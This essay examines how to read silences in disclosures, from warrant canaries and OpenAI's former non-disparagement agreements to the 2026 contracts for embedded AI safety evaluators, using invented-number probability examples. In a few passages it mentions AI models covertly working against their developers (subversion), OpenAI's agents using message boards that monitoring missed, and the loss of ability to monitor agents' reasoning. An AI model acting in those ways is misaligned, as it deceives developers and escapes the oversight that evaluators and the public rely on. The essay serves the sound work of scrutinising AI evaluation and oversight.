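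Riseup provides email and other services to activists. When it failed to update its canary in late 2016, users worried that it had received a secret order. A court had in fact issued sealed warrants. But users couldn't tell from the missed update whose data the court wanted, so those who weren't under investigation had as much reason to worry as those who were. Riseup later updated its canary but removed the statement that it was not under a gag order.

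Other organisations gave reasons for removing their canaries. The secure-communications company Silent Circle removed its canary in 2016 and called this a business decision, but a company under a gag might have said the same. In February 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, removed its canary and said that a state authority had made a voluntary enquiry and required confidentiality. This explanation left readers with much less to work out.

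Even without a canary, a company can signal that it is under a secret order. Ladar Levison, who founded the email service Lavabit, shut down his servers after receiving secret orders for customer records, and hinted that the law stopped him from explaining. Wexler recounts that journalists correctly guessed he was fighting such an order but couldn't tell what kind. His signal was easier to believe than a missing canary sentence because people rarely close their own business by mistake. An evaluator that publicly gave up its access to a developer would send a similar signal through a similar sort of sacrifice.

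### Neglect, wording and second orders

In 2015, EFF and four partners started Canary Watch, a project to list canaries and monitor them for changes. It began with 11 canaries and had almost 70 when it closed in May 2016. EFF said the project had achieved its goals but that monitoring had been difficult. Companies updated their canaries days or weeks late, or stopped updating them. They also moved canaries to new addresses, changed the grammar, or removed canaries and later put them back unchanged. These lapses and changes caused many false alarms.

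EFF also mentioned that nobody had ordered or asked it to close Canary Watch. Without that sentence, some readers would probably have wondered.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 companies with canaries receive a secret order in a given year, and 18 of those remove their canary. The other two forget, or a court stops them. The table shows how the inference from a missing canary to a secret order depends on how many companies without an order carelessly let their canary lapse.

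| Companies without an order that lose their canary anyway | Chance of an order if the canary is missing | Chance of an order if the canary is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

Before checking the canary, a reader would put the chance of an order at 2%. If 10% of companies without an order neglect to update their canary, a missing canary raises that chance to about 16%, so about five in six missing canaries are false alarms. Neglect barely affects the reassurance from an up-to-date canary, because few companies with an order still publish one. For most customers, a canary may therefore be useful mainly for the reassurance it gives while it keeps appearing.

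That reassurance depends on the law. If courts secretly made half of the companies with orders keep their canaries in place, a company with an up-to-date canary would still have a 1.1% chance of being under an order, about five times the figure in the table. SpiderOak, a cloud storage company, tried to make this kind of compulsion harder by having three people in different places sign the message it published every six months. The authorities would have had to enlist all three to publish a false one, but requiring three signatures also made it more likely that someone would forget to sign.

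How often a company can use its canary depends on the wording. A company can state that it has *never* received a secret order only until the first one arrives, and customers then have no way to learn of a second. A statement that covers only the past six months can return, but customers then learn only that no secret order arrived in that period. Large companies have a particular problem, since one with hundreds of millions of users is likely to receive a secret order eventually. An evaluator that works with several developers would have the same difficulty with a general statement that it is under no secret restrictions. If the statement disappeared, readers wouldn't know which developer was responsible, and they couldn't tell if the evaluator later signed a second restrictive contract.

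Australia has made some canaries illegal. In 2015 it created a special warrant for access to journalists' communications data and made it a crime to "disclose information about the existence or non-existence" of such a warrant. A 1995 law had probably done the same for interception warrants. Even a truthful denial is illegal, so nobody can lawfully start a canary about these warrants. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* therefore advises organisations to take legal advice before publishing a canary. METR, by choice, similarly warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model.

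### The list of former OpenAI staff

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Several prominent people had just left, and Piper wrote, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that outsiders were speculating about the reasons because no former employee was talking.

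Employees who refused to sign risked losing company shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their shares. It also said it would release them from the promise not to criticise the company, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

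Some outsiders wanted to hear this from the former employees themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised and said he hadn't known about the threats to people's shares. Gizmodo then reported that leaked documents with his signature suggested he had.

The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed finding out who was still bound by a non-disparagement agreement by inviting anyone who wasn't to say so. It included an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, though only five had publicly reported being released. The first version counted at least 12 people on the list who now worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations. The post argued that the public would struggle to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI while a contract stopped them from criticising a leading developer.

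The list relied on other people speaking. As one commenter explained, if Bob and Joe have been released and say so, Alice's silence stands out more. A company with a warrant canary publishes a statement in advance that it can later remove, but the former employees had published no such statement.

This works only if most people who are free to speak do so. Suppose that exactly 500 people signed, OpenAI released 475 of them, and only the five reported it. Of the 495 silent people, 25 would still be bound. That is 5.1%, almost the same as the 5% of all signatories who are still bound. If 80% of the released people had spoken, only 120 people would be silent, and 21% of them would still be bound.

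The number of reports was also too small to show how many people OpenAI had released. If it had released only 250 people and 2% of them had spoken, there would again have been five reports. The low number was equally consistent with OpenAI having broken its promise and with most people not wanting to speak.

### What the replies revealed

The post named several of the former employees in leadership positions. After people replied, its writers removed four names, leaving five. Three of the four had never signed, including Geoffrey Irving of the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), who had left OpenAI before earning any shares. The fourth, Beth Barnes of METR, had signed but had recently been released.

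Someone who was still bound couldn't have replied honestly without breaking the agreement, so these replies don't suggest that the other five were free too. They do show that having worked at OpenAI was a poor guide to whether someone had signed, since a reader who assumed all nine were bound would have been wrong about at least four.

Before Irving clearly denied being bound, a former colleague had argued that he was free because he had already criticised OpenAI in public. Another commenter objected that Irving might have been saying only what he thought he could get away with. He might have been, but public criticism is still evidence of freedom, because people under such an agreement have a strong reason to avoid criticising the company. Silence is much weaker evidence that someone is bound, since many free people never criticise a former employer.

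A person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 described a problem that the list hadn't allowed for. OpenAI had released this person from the promise not to criticise, but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. Even saying "I used to be bound, but now I'm not" would have revealed that the agreement had existed, so the former employee stayed silent until OpenAI gave permission to speak. Readers of the list would have assumed this person was still bound.

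OpenAI had sent others different wording, saying that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement". That seemed to cover the secrecy clause as well, but it wasn't a formal release. Barnes noted that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so she didn't know the legal status of OpenAI's email. A cautious person could therefore have received such an email and still not known what it was safe to say.

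Piper wrote in the discussion that OpenAI had widely retracted the agreement. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her afterwards that they were free. She couldn't identify anything they had in common that would have let OpenAI release them and not most others. Many more had since confirmed their release to her, and nobody had contacted her anonymously to report still being bound. Some who had signed before 2019 hadn't received an email, but OpenAI had reliably released those who asked. She thought most people had chosen not to comment.

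Her evidence is better than the silence on the list. If OpenAI had released only half of the signatories, the chance that six people picked at random had all been released would be about 1 in 64. Her sources weren't a random sample, since people willing to talk to a journalist may differ from those who aren't. But she asked people privately, which removed one of the main reasons for staying silent in public.

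Piper made an exception for people with mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. She thought this group probably included Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Readers had more reason to suspect that these people were still bound, but that was because of the exception in OpenAI's announcement and had little to do with their silence.

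Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been released from the agreement, gave further reasons why so few people had spoken. Some legal doubts remained, and OpenAI had other ways to retaliate. Some people were taking their time, while others didn't want to be associated with a controversy or didn't want to criticise OpenAI anyway. The list's compilers found it harder to understand why people in policy and evaluation stayed silent, because those people had a professional reason to reassure the public. Silence from an official who oversees AI companies should indeed raise more suspicion than silence from a retired engineer. But Hilton also argued that officials and evaluators usually avoid criticising individual companies in order to look impartial. To the extent that he was right, the agreement would have changed little of what they said in public.

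Commenters also discussed what would prove that the agreement had influenced someone. One suggested looking for a person in a position of trust who had said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have known something bad that an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have let them mention. Such evidence would be convincing, but it would rarely come to light, because an influenced person and an uninfluenced one can make the same bland remark. For this reason, another commenter thought outsiders would be unwise to believe a signatory who swore that the agreement had never affected their work, even if the signatory was telling the truth.

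Barnes's account is the most useful for readers of AI evaluations, because she had signed the agreement and then worked at METR. She had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she didn't recall worrying about financial penalties. She wrote that the agreement probably had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

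She thought other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already rule out criticism based on what people have seen inside a company. Companies can also apply informal pressure by becoming less keen to collaborate, enforcing confidentiality more strictly, or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Many researchers also want people to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

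This is one person's recollection, and someone who runs an evaluation organisation has a reason to say that a secret agreement didn't compromise her. But she wrote that she and many others had felt restricted from sharing honest criticism beyond a few trusted people. If she is right, even a complete list of who had signed would not have shown most of the pressure to keep quiet.

Barnes also liked an idea she attributed to "Paul", under which companies would publish specially marked statements and employees could anonymously attach objections for the public to see. A developer might mark its promise to pause development at a certain level of risk. If employees trusted the anonymity, a lack of objections would be more reassuring than ordinary silence from staff, because they could object with little risk to themselves. Without that trust, the lack of objections would tell the public almost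 nothing.

### When a contract can require the canary

The First Amendment restrains the government, so it gives little help to someone who has signed a private contract. As a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, contracts can compel speech as well as forbid it. A developer could ban an evaluator from publishing a canary or require it to keep an existing one in place. It could also copy the Australian approach and forbid any comment on whether secret terms exist. Unlike the government, which has to fit its gag orders around whatever a company has already published, a developer can read the evaluator's website first and draft the contract to cover any canary it finds.

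It's less clear whether a court would enforce a contract that required someone to lie. The commenter, who wasn't a lawyer, thought a judge might reject such a term as unconscionable or contrary to public policy. But the evaluator would first have to break the contract and risk a lawsuit. Barnes had received legal advice that the whole OpenAI agreement was probably unenforceable, but another commenter said that legal battles are risky and expensive even for people who would probably win.

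A canary that contracts require gagged evaluators to publish could be worse than none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 evaluators are under a secret gag, and that 72 of the 80 free ones publish a statement that they aren't. If all the gagged evaluators stay silent, every published statement is true. If contracts require half of them to publish it anyway, 10 of the 82 statements are false, or 12%. If contracts require all of them to, 20 of the 92 are false, or 22%. An evaluator that published the statement would then be slightly more likely to be gagged than one chosen at random, because all the gagged evaluators would publish it but only 90% of the free ones would.

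Most developers probably wouldn't go that far. The same commenter found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to volunteer a lie. A lawsuit would also reveal the secret term and attract far more attention than the missing statement. The list of former OpenAI staff therefore had some practical protection even without the First Amendment, but future contracts could remove it by explicitly addressing canaries.

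A statement that someone is under no secret agreement also can't warn readers about an agreement that person hasn't yet been asked to sign. OpenAI presented its agreement when people left, and many current employees didn't know about it. Those employees could all have truthfully published such a statement, and readers would have learned nothing about what they would be asked to sign when they left. In 2024 several LessWrong users added such statements to their profiles, and one suggested dating them and updating them at least once a year. That would help reveal secret agreements that people had already signed, but a person could still truthfully post the statement while bound by a gag that they were allowed to mention.

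Evaluators have an advantage over internet companies, which can't negotiate the letters they receive from the FBI. An evaluator can refuse a contract or insist on a right to disclose its restrictions. If it signs without that right and later has to take its canary down, readers can hold it partly responsible for its silence.

A developer can also punish an evaluator for removing its canary by not inviting it back, with no need to go to court. If an evaluator keeps quiet only because it fears losing access, its canary will still be in place and still be true.

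## Contract terms that make silence easier to read

The best time for an evaluator to bargain over its restrictions is before the tests start. The developer doesn't yet know whether the results will be good or bad, so a promise to publish them is easier to make. Economists call such a promise a precommitment. Restaurant managers in Maricopa County made one when they agreed to let the county post their grade before they knew what it would be.

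In 2026 evaluators proposed or negotiated several contract terms that make some silences easier to interpret, but developers can get around each one. The numbers in the examples are again invented.

### Announcing the work before the results

In the running example, a system with an announced evaluation and no favourable report has a 40% chance of being dangerous. If readers think there is only a 50% chance that anyone tested the system, the chance that it is dangerous is 13.9%. A developer that announces the evaluation at the start can't later let people think there wasn't one.

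OpenAI gave up that option when it named its four assessors on 16 November. But readers know much better what to expect from some of them than from others. Apollo promised two reports, one on training and one on testing, internal use and detection, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI listed the four claims Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion (covertly working against their developers).
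- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Readers can check the reports against these four claims, so they will easily notice if the reports contain verdicts on three and never mention the fourth. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish findings as the work goes on. If it publishes nothing for six months, readers won't notice a missing report, because they weren't expecting a particular one.

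A developer can get around this term by running private trials first and announcing only the evaluations whose trials went well. The public then sees announced evaluations that nearly all have favorable results.

A fixed publication date removes another excuse for a missing report, that it isn't finished. Suppose a fifth of the favourable reports in the running example are still with the editors when a reader checks. Reports are then missing for 68% of dangerous systems and 28% of safe ones, so a system without a report has a 21% chance of being dangerous. If any report that will be published must appear by a known date, a system still without one after that date has a 40% chance of being dangerous.

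Apollo's team will spend four months inside OpenAI. However, Apollo didn't say when the pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story. Without a start date, outsiders can't tell when a report is late. Even with a firm date, the developer can hand over important data in the last week, and the evaluator then has to choose between a thin report and a late one.

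The contract can also require a public notice if either side pulls out. In the earlier example of a pilot with a silent exit, 71% of the developers that left had weak controls, but readers couldn't see which developers had left. A notice would identify them. It should also state which side ended the work, because an evaluator might leave for reasons unrelated to the developer, such as a staff shortage. The two sides could still avoid a notice by agreeing to finish early and calling the work complete, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back might agree to this.

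### The evaluators' September letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after OpenAI's chief executive promised embedded evaluations, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published its own terms for them. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would give evaluators full editorial control and rule out pay that depends on their findings, as well as any other significant business with the developer. Companies would also host several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, Reuters reported.

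The letter would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in five areas: intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Limiting the grounds matters because a confidentiality rule can suppress bad news more often than good news. In an earlier example, this raised the risk for a system with no report from 7.4% to 14.9%. A short list of grounds should make redaction more even between good and bad news, but security covers nearly any serious finding about an AI system's defences. A lot therefore depends on who settles disputes about whether a ground applies.

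The letter also calls for a "time-limited" redaction process. This could mean that the developer has a fixed period, say 30 days, to ask for cuts. It then can't delay a report indefinitely, and readers know when a missing report should concern them. It could also mean that the cuts themselves expire, so the hidden text eventually comes out and people can compare it with what the evaluator wrote at the time. An evaluator that expects this has more reason not to soften its findings. But a developer could accept an expiry date two years away, because few people will still be using the model by then.

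The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of evaluation terms, as an example of such conditions in practice, and cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adoption. METR's work was the Frontier Risk Report, whose pilot let companies leave silently, so adopting the standard, at least to the extent that METR did, did not rule out a silent exit.

Standard contract terms make a missing clause easier to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that developers usually grant deep access through bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees. When every contract is different, an outsider who sees no right to disclose redactions can't tell whether the developer refused it or nobody asked for it. If most developers had signed a standard contract that included this right, a developer that struck it out would have to explain why.

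### What the companies asked for in October

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over publication as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

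Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It also said that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the *full* text. Neither reply flatly contradicts the anonymous sources, since both could be true even if the companies sought approval over part of a text or over some evaluators' texts.

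Anthropic's tiered scheme follows the same division, giving METR much more freedom to publish than evaluators on the lowest tier. Anthropic has a practical reason to restrict new evaluators, who are more likely to misread the systems or leak something by accident. But this puts the strictest control on the evaluators readers know least about. Anthropic also decides when a new firm gets more freedom, so the firm's first few favourable reports deserve less weight than the same words from METR. It isn't clear which rules will cover Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, with the details of access and reporting still to be settled.

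Some proposals unrelated to editing could also affect what evaluators publish. The companies and evaluators discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both would help protect trade secrets. The second would also confine an evaluator's embedded work to one company, so the evaluator would have more to lose by offending that company.

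### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

In November Apollo made unusually specific terms public. In the version that Mowshowitz quotes, they are:

- OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".
- Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.
- Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently.
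- If OpenAI declines an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

| | What the September letter asks for | What Apollo has |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A time-limited process on five grounds | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| Access | The same as the company's highly privileged staff | Agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold some information |
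| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |

Apollo Research calls the rights to explain redactions and to report a refused attestation "meta-transparency." These rights help because readers often can't tell why a report doesn't mention a subject. The evaluator may have looked and found nothing, found something it couldn't publish, or never had the chance to look. Apollo says its reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, so readers should be able to tell these cases apart more often.

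However, an evaluator can't disclose a limit it doesn't know about. METR's June report used OpenAI's monitoring to reassure readers and didn't mention the message boards that OpenAI later said its agents had been using since May. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold data merely because it could look bad, UA.News reports, but Apollo would have trouble spotting a breach. Meta-transparency also loses its value if evaluators bury an important restriction in three pages of standard caveats.

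The attestation rule has a good purpose, because employees can be wrong. Suppose employees report 100 problems to Apollo, and 70 are real. OpenAI never attests to a false claim, but it also refuses to attest to half of the true ones because they are embarrassing. Of its 65 refusals, 35 (54%) concern real problems. If it attested to every true claim, a refusal would mean that the employee was mistaken. A refusal therefore doesn't prove a cover-up. But it could still alarm a reader who had thought such a problem very unlikely, because it shows that somebody inside the company had reported one.

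The public will learn more from a refusal if Apollo can describe the claim OpenAI refused to confirm. If Apollo could report that OpenAI declined to confirm an account of how it monitored one training run, readers would know where to be careful. They would learn very little from hearing only that OpenAI declined three attestations, particularly if its lawyers are reluctant to sign anything.

### What a redaction notice adds

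Redaction statements can be useful even when readers never see the redacted text. In the earlier example, 30 of the evaluator's 60 adverse findings end up as endorsements. This time, we assume the findings are softened because the developer removes the worst evidence as confidential. The evaluator endorses 880 of 1,000 systems, and 70 of those (8.0%) are dangerous.

Now suppose the contract requires a notice on any report with important redactions. The notice appears on 80% of the softened reports. It also appears on 10% of the others, where the developer had harmless reasons for its redactions.

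| | Dangerous, report softened | Dangerous, evaluator missed it | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the notice | 24 | 4 | 81 | 25.7% |
| Without the notice | 6 | 36 | 729 | 5.4% |
| All endorsed systems | 30 | 40 | 810 | 8.0% |

An endorsement without the notice lowers the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to 5.4%, close to the 4.7% for a completely free evaluator. An endorsement with the notice raises it from 10% to 25.7%, so the reader is more worried than before the evaluation despite the favourable report. Most systems endorsed with the notice are still safe (81 out of 109), so the notice is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that anyone hid a danger.

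These figures depend on the notice being uncommon. In the next table, the notice still appears on 80% of softened reports, but its frequency on the rest varies.

| Other reports that carry the notice | Chance of danger with the notice | Chance of danger without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| 30% | 12.9% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

If the notice is as common on ordinary reports as on softened ones, readers learn nothing from it. A cautious evaluator might add it to every report to protect itself, much as some food companies print "may contain nuts" on all their products. A developer could also make the notice uninformative on purpose, by asking for one sizeable but innocent cut in each report so that the softened reports don't stand out.

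Readers are less likely to start ignoring a redaction notice if it is more detailed. If it identifies the conclusion that lost evidence and gives a rough idea of how much was removed, they can tell whether the deletion was a supplier's name or a test result. Reuters reports OpenAI's position that evaluators can disclose whether "major" redactions were made, which leaves evaluators and OpenAI to argue over what counts as major. Keeping the wording the same from one report to the next would also help, because readers notice a change only if changes are rare. Warrant canaries need fixed wording for the same reason.

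A missing notice is reassuring only if the evaluator was free to include one. METR and Redwood lacked that freedom in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, though they'd had it in some earlier evaluations, Channel NewsAsia reported. They said they expected more transparency in future. Apollo's terms are better than the terms of that review, which ended only about three months before the announcement of Apollo's pilot.

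### The other agreements and their critics

METR agreed to examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that run. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

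OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones noticed. METR had published its proposal in October, so anyone can compare what it asked for with what it got. An evaluator can publish its proposed scope without anyone's permission before negotiations start, and this may be the easiest way to make a narrow scope visible.

The strongest complaints were about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo,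 Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That seems fair, though limited. Apollo, for example, will be able to query unfinished versions of models and see training records with the models' available reasoning, which is far more than most outside testers used to get.

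Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they don't meet Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI tied them to the White House Accord, a voluntary commitment signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord doesn't cover how companies should conduct independent reviews, so it is much easier to meet.

The critics are right that narrow access matters, and no disclosure clause makes up for it. Suppose that losing access to informal conversations and Slack reduces the share of dangers an evaluator finds from 60% to 40%. If the evaluator is free to publish everything and gives no warning, the remaining risk is then 6.3% instead of 4.3%. Meta-transparency lets the evaluator tell readers to make that adjustment, but the evaluator still misses the additional dangers.

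Goodfire's agreement is the hardest to assess. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and he relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining showed some independence, but readers should still treat Goodfire's work as potentially very valuable help for OpenAI's engineers, not as another independent verdict.

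### Three dismissals

While OpenAI was finalising these contracts, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

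Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the firings "pretextual".

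OpenAI rejected this on 9 October. It said a thorough investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It added that it generally keeps employment matters private and remained committed to outside assessors. The statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

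Outsiders can't settle this from what either side has published. Korbak had posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. OpenAI's defenders can cite the post as a sign that the company evidently tolerated open criticism, but critics can reply that he lost his job about three weeks later. Korbak and Balesni both worried that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened, and OpenAI signed METR up again in November, although on a narrower scope than METR wanted.

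Whichever account is right, a colleague who wants to keep her job may well say less to evaluators than the rules allow, because both accounts involve dealings with outside evaluators and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained where the three crossed the line. Apollo's contract could make her more cautious, since she can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo unless OpenAI has approved her or knows about the contact. If she says nothing, there is nothing to redact and no attestation for OpenAI to refuse, so Apollo's report would contain no trace of her silence.

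### Corrections from employees

Employees could speak to the public without going through an evaluator if companies adopted marked statements, an idea that Barnes of METR attributed to "Paul" and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018. Before it knows whether anyone will object, the company agrees to let employees attach anonymous corrections to its marked statements. This makes a marked statement with no corrections more believable than an ordinary press release.

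How much more the public can learn from silence depends on how many people know the truth and how safe they feel objecting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a marked statement is false, that 20 employees would know if it were, and that each of them has a 10% chance of objecting. The chance that none of them objects to a false statement is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If nobody objects, the chance that the statement is false falls from 10% to 1.3%.

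If each frightened employee has only a 2% chance of objecting, all 20 stay quiet 67% of the time, and the chance that an uncorrected statement is false is 6.9%. So events like the October dismissals could weaken the scheme a lot even if the software protected everyone's identity perfectly, because the scheme also depends on employees believing that they are protected.

A company could also limit knowledge of an awkward fact to three people, who would each be easy to identify. Or it could mark only its safest statements and make the doubtful ones in interviews. Readers would then need to notice which claims lack the mark, and they haven't been very good at noticing what is missing. An angry employee could also attach a false objection without penalty. For these reasons, the scheme probably works best for a short list of important promises that many employees can check, such as a promise to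 run certain tests before a release.

### The next invitation

The terms so far cover what a developer does to a report and whether the report appears at all. They do not cover self-censorship. An evaluator that fears losing access can soften its own first draft, leaving the developer nothing to cut.

In the notice example, 80% of softened reports carried a notice because the developer had softened them. If the evaluator had softened them, they would carry the notice no more often than other reports, and the risk would be 8.0% with or without it. If each side did half of the softening, the risk would be 17.8% with the notice and 6.7% without it. Readers would still learn something from the notice, but only about softening by the developer.

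In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum responds to this pressure by asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Both would help, particularly for a small organisation that one lawsuit could close. But a developer can still punish a critic by not arranging another evaluation. It can say its priorities have changed, and sometimes that will be true.

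A contract could guarantee access for several evaluations in advance. The evaluator could then be blunter in the early reports, though it would still be thinking about renewal, and the pressure to soften its reports would grow as the last guaranteed evaluation approached. The developer would also still control how helpful it was, and could take a long time to answer the evaluator's questions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. In November Apollo called its own pilot a first step towards broader access and disclosure rights. Apollo has good reason to accept imperfect terms, because it may learn more in four months inside OpenAI than in years outside. But the next step also needs OpenAI's agreement, which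 Apollo will be hoping to get while it writes its two reports.

Some of the pressure on evaluators may come from outside their contracts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. He compares the arrangement to oil companies' investors paying for environmental inspectors.

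His evidence shows connections but not that anybody softened a report. It is also unclear which way any bias would run, because many of these charities exist to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and might prefer an alarming finding. Still, shared funders and colleagues make it more likely that several evaluators will overlook the same things. In an earlier example, three favourable reports cut the risk to 1.0%, but only because the evaluators' mistakes were unrelated. Agreement among OpenAI's assessors should therefore count for less.

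Conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, both among OpenAI's protocols for the November assessments, partly address this. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A developer and an evaluator can't make all of these changes on their own. As long as the developer picks its own evaluators, each evaluator will know that the developer decides whether to hire it again next year.
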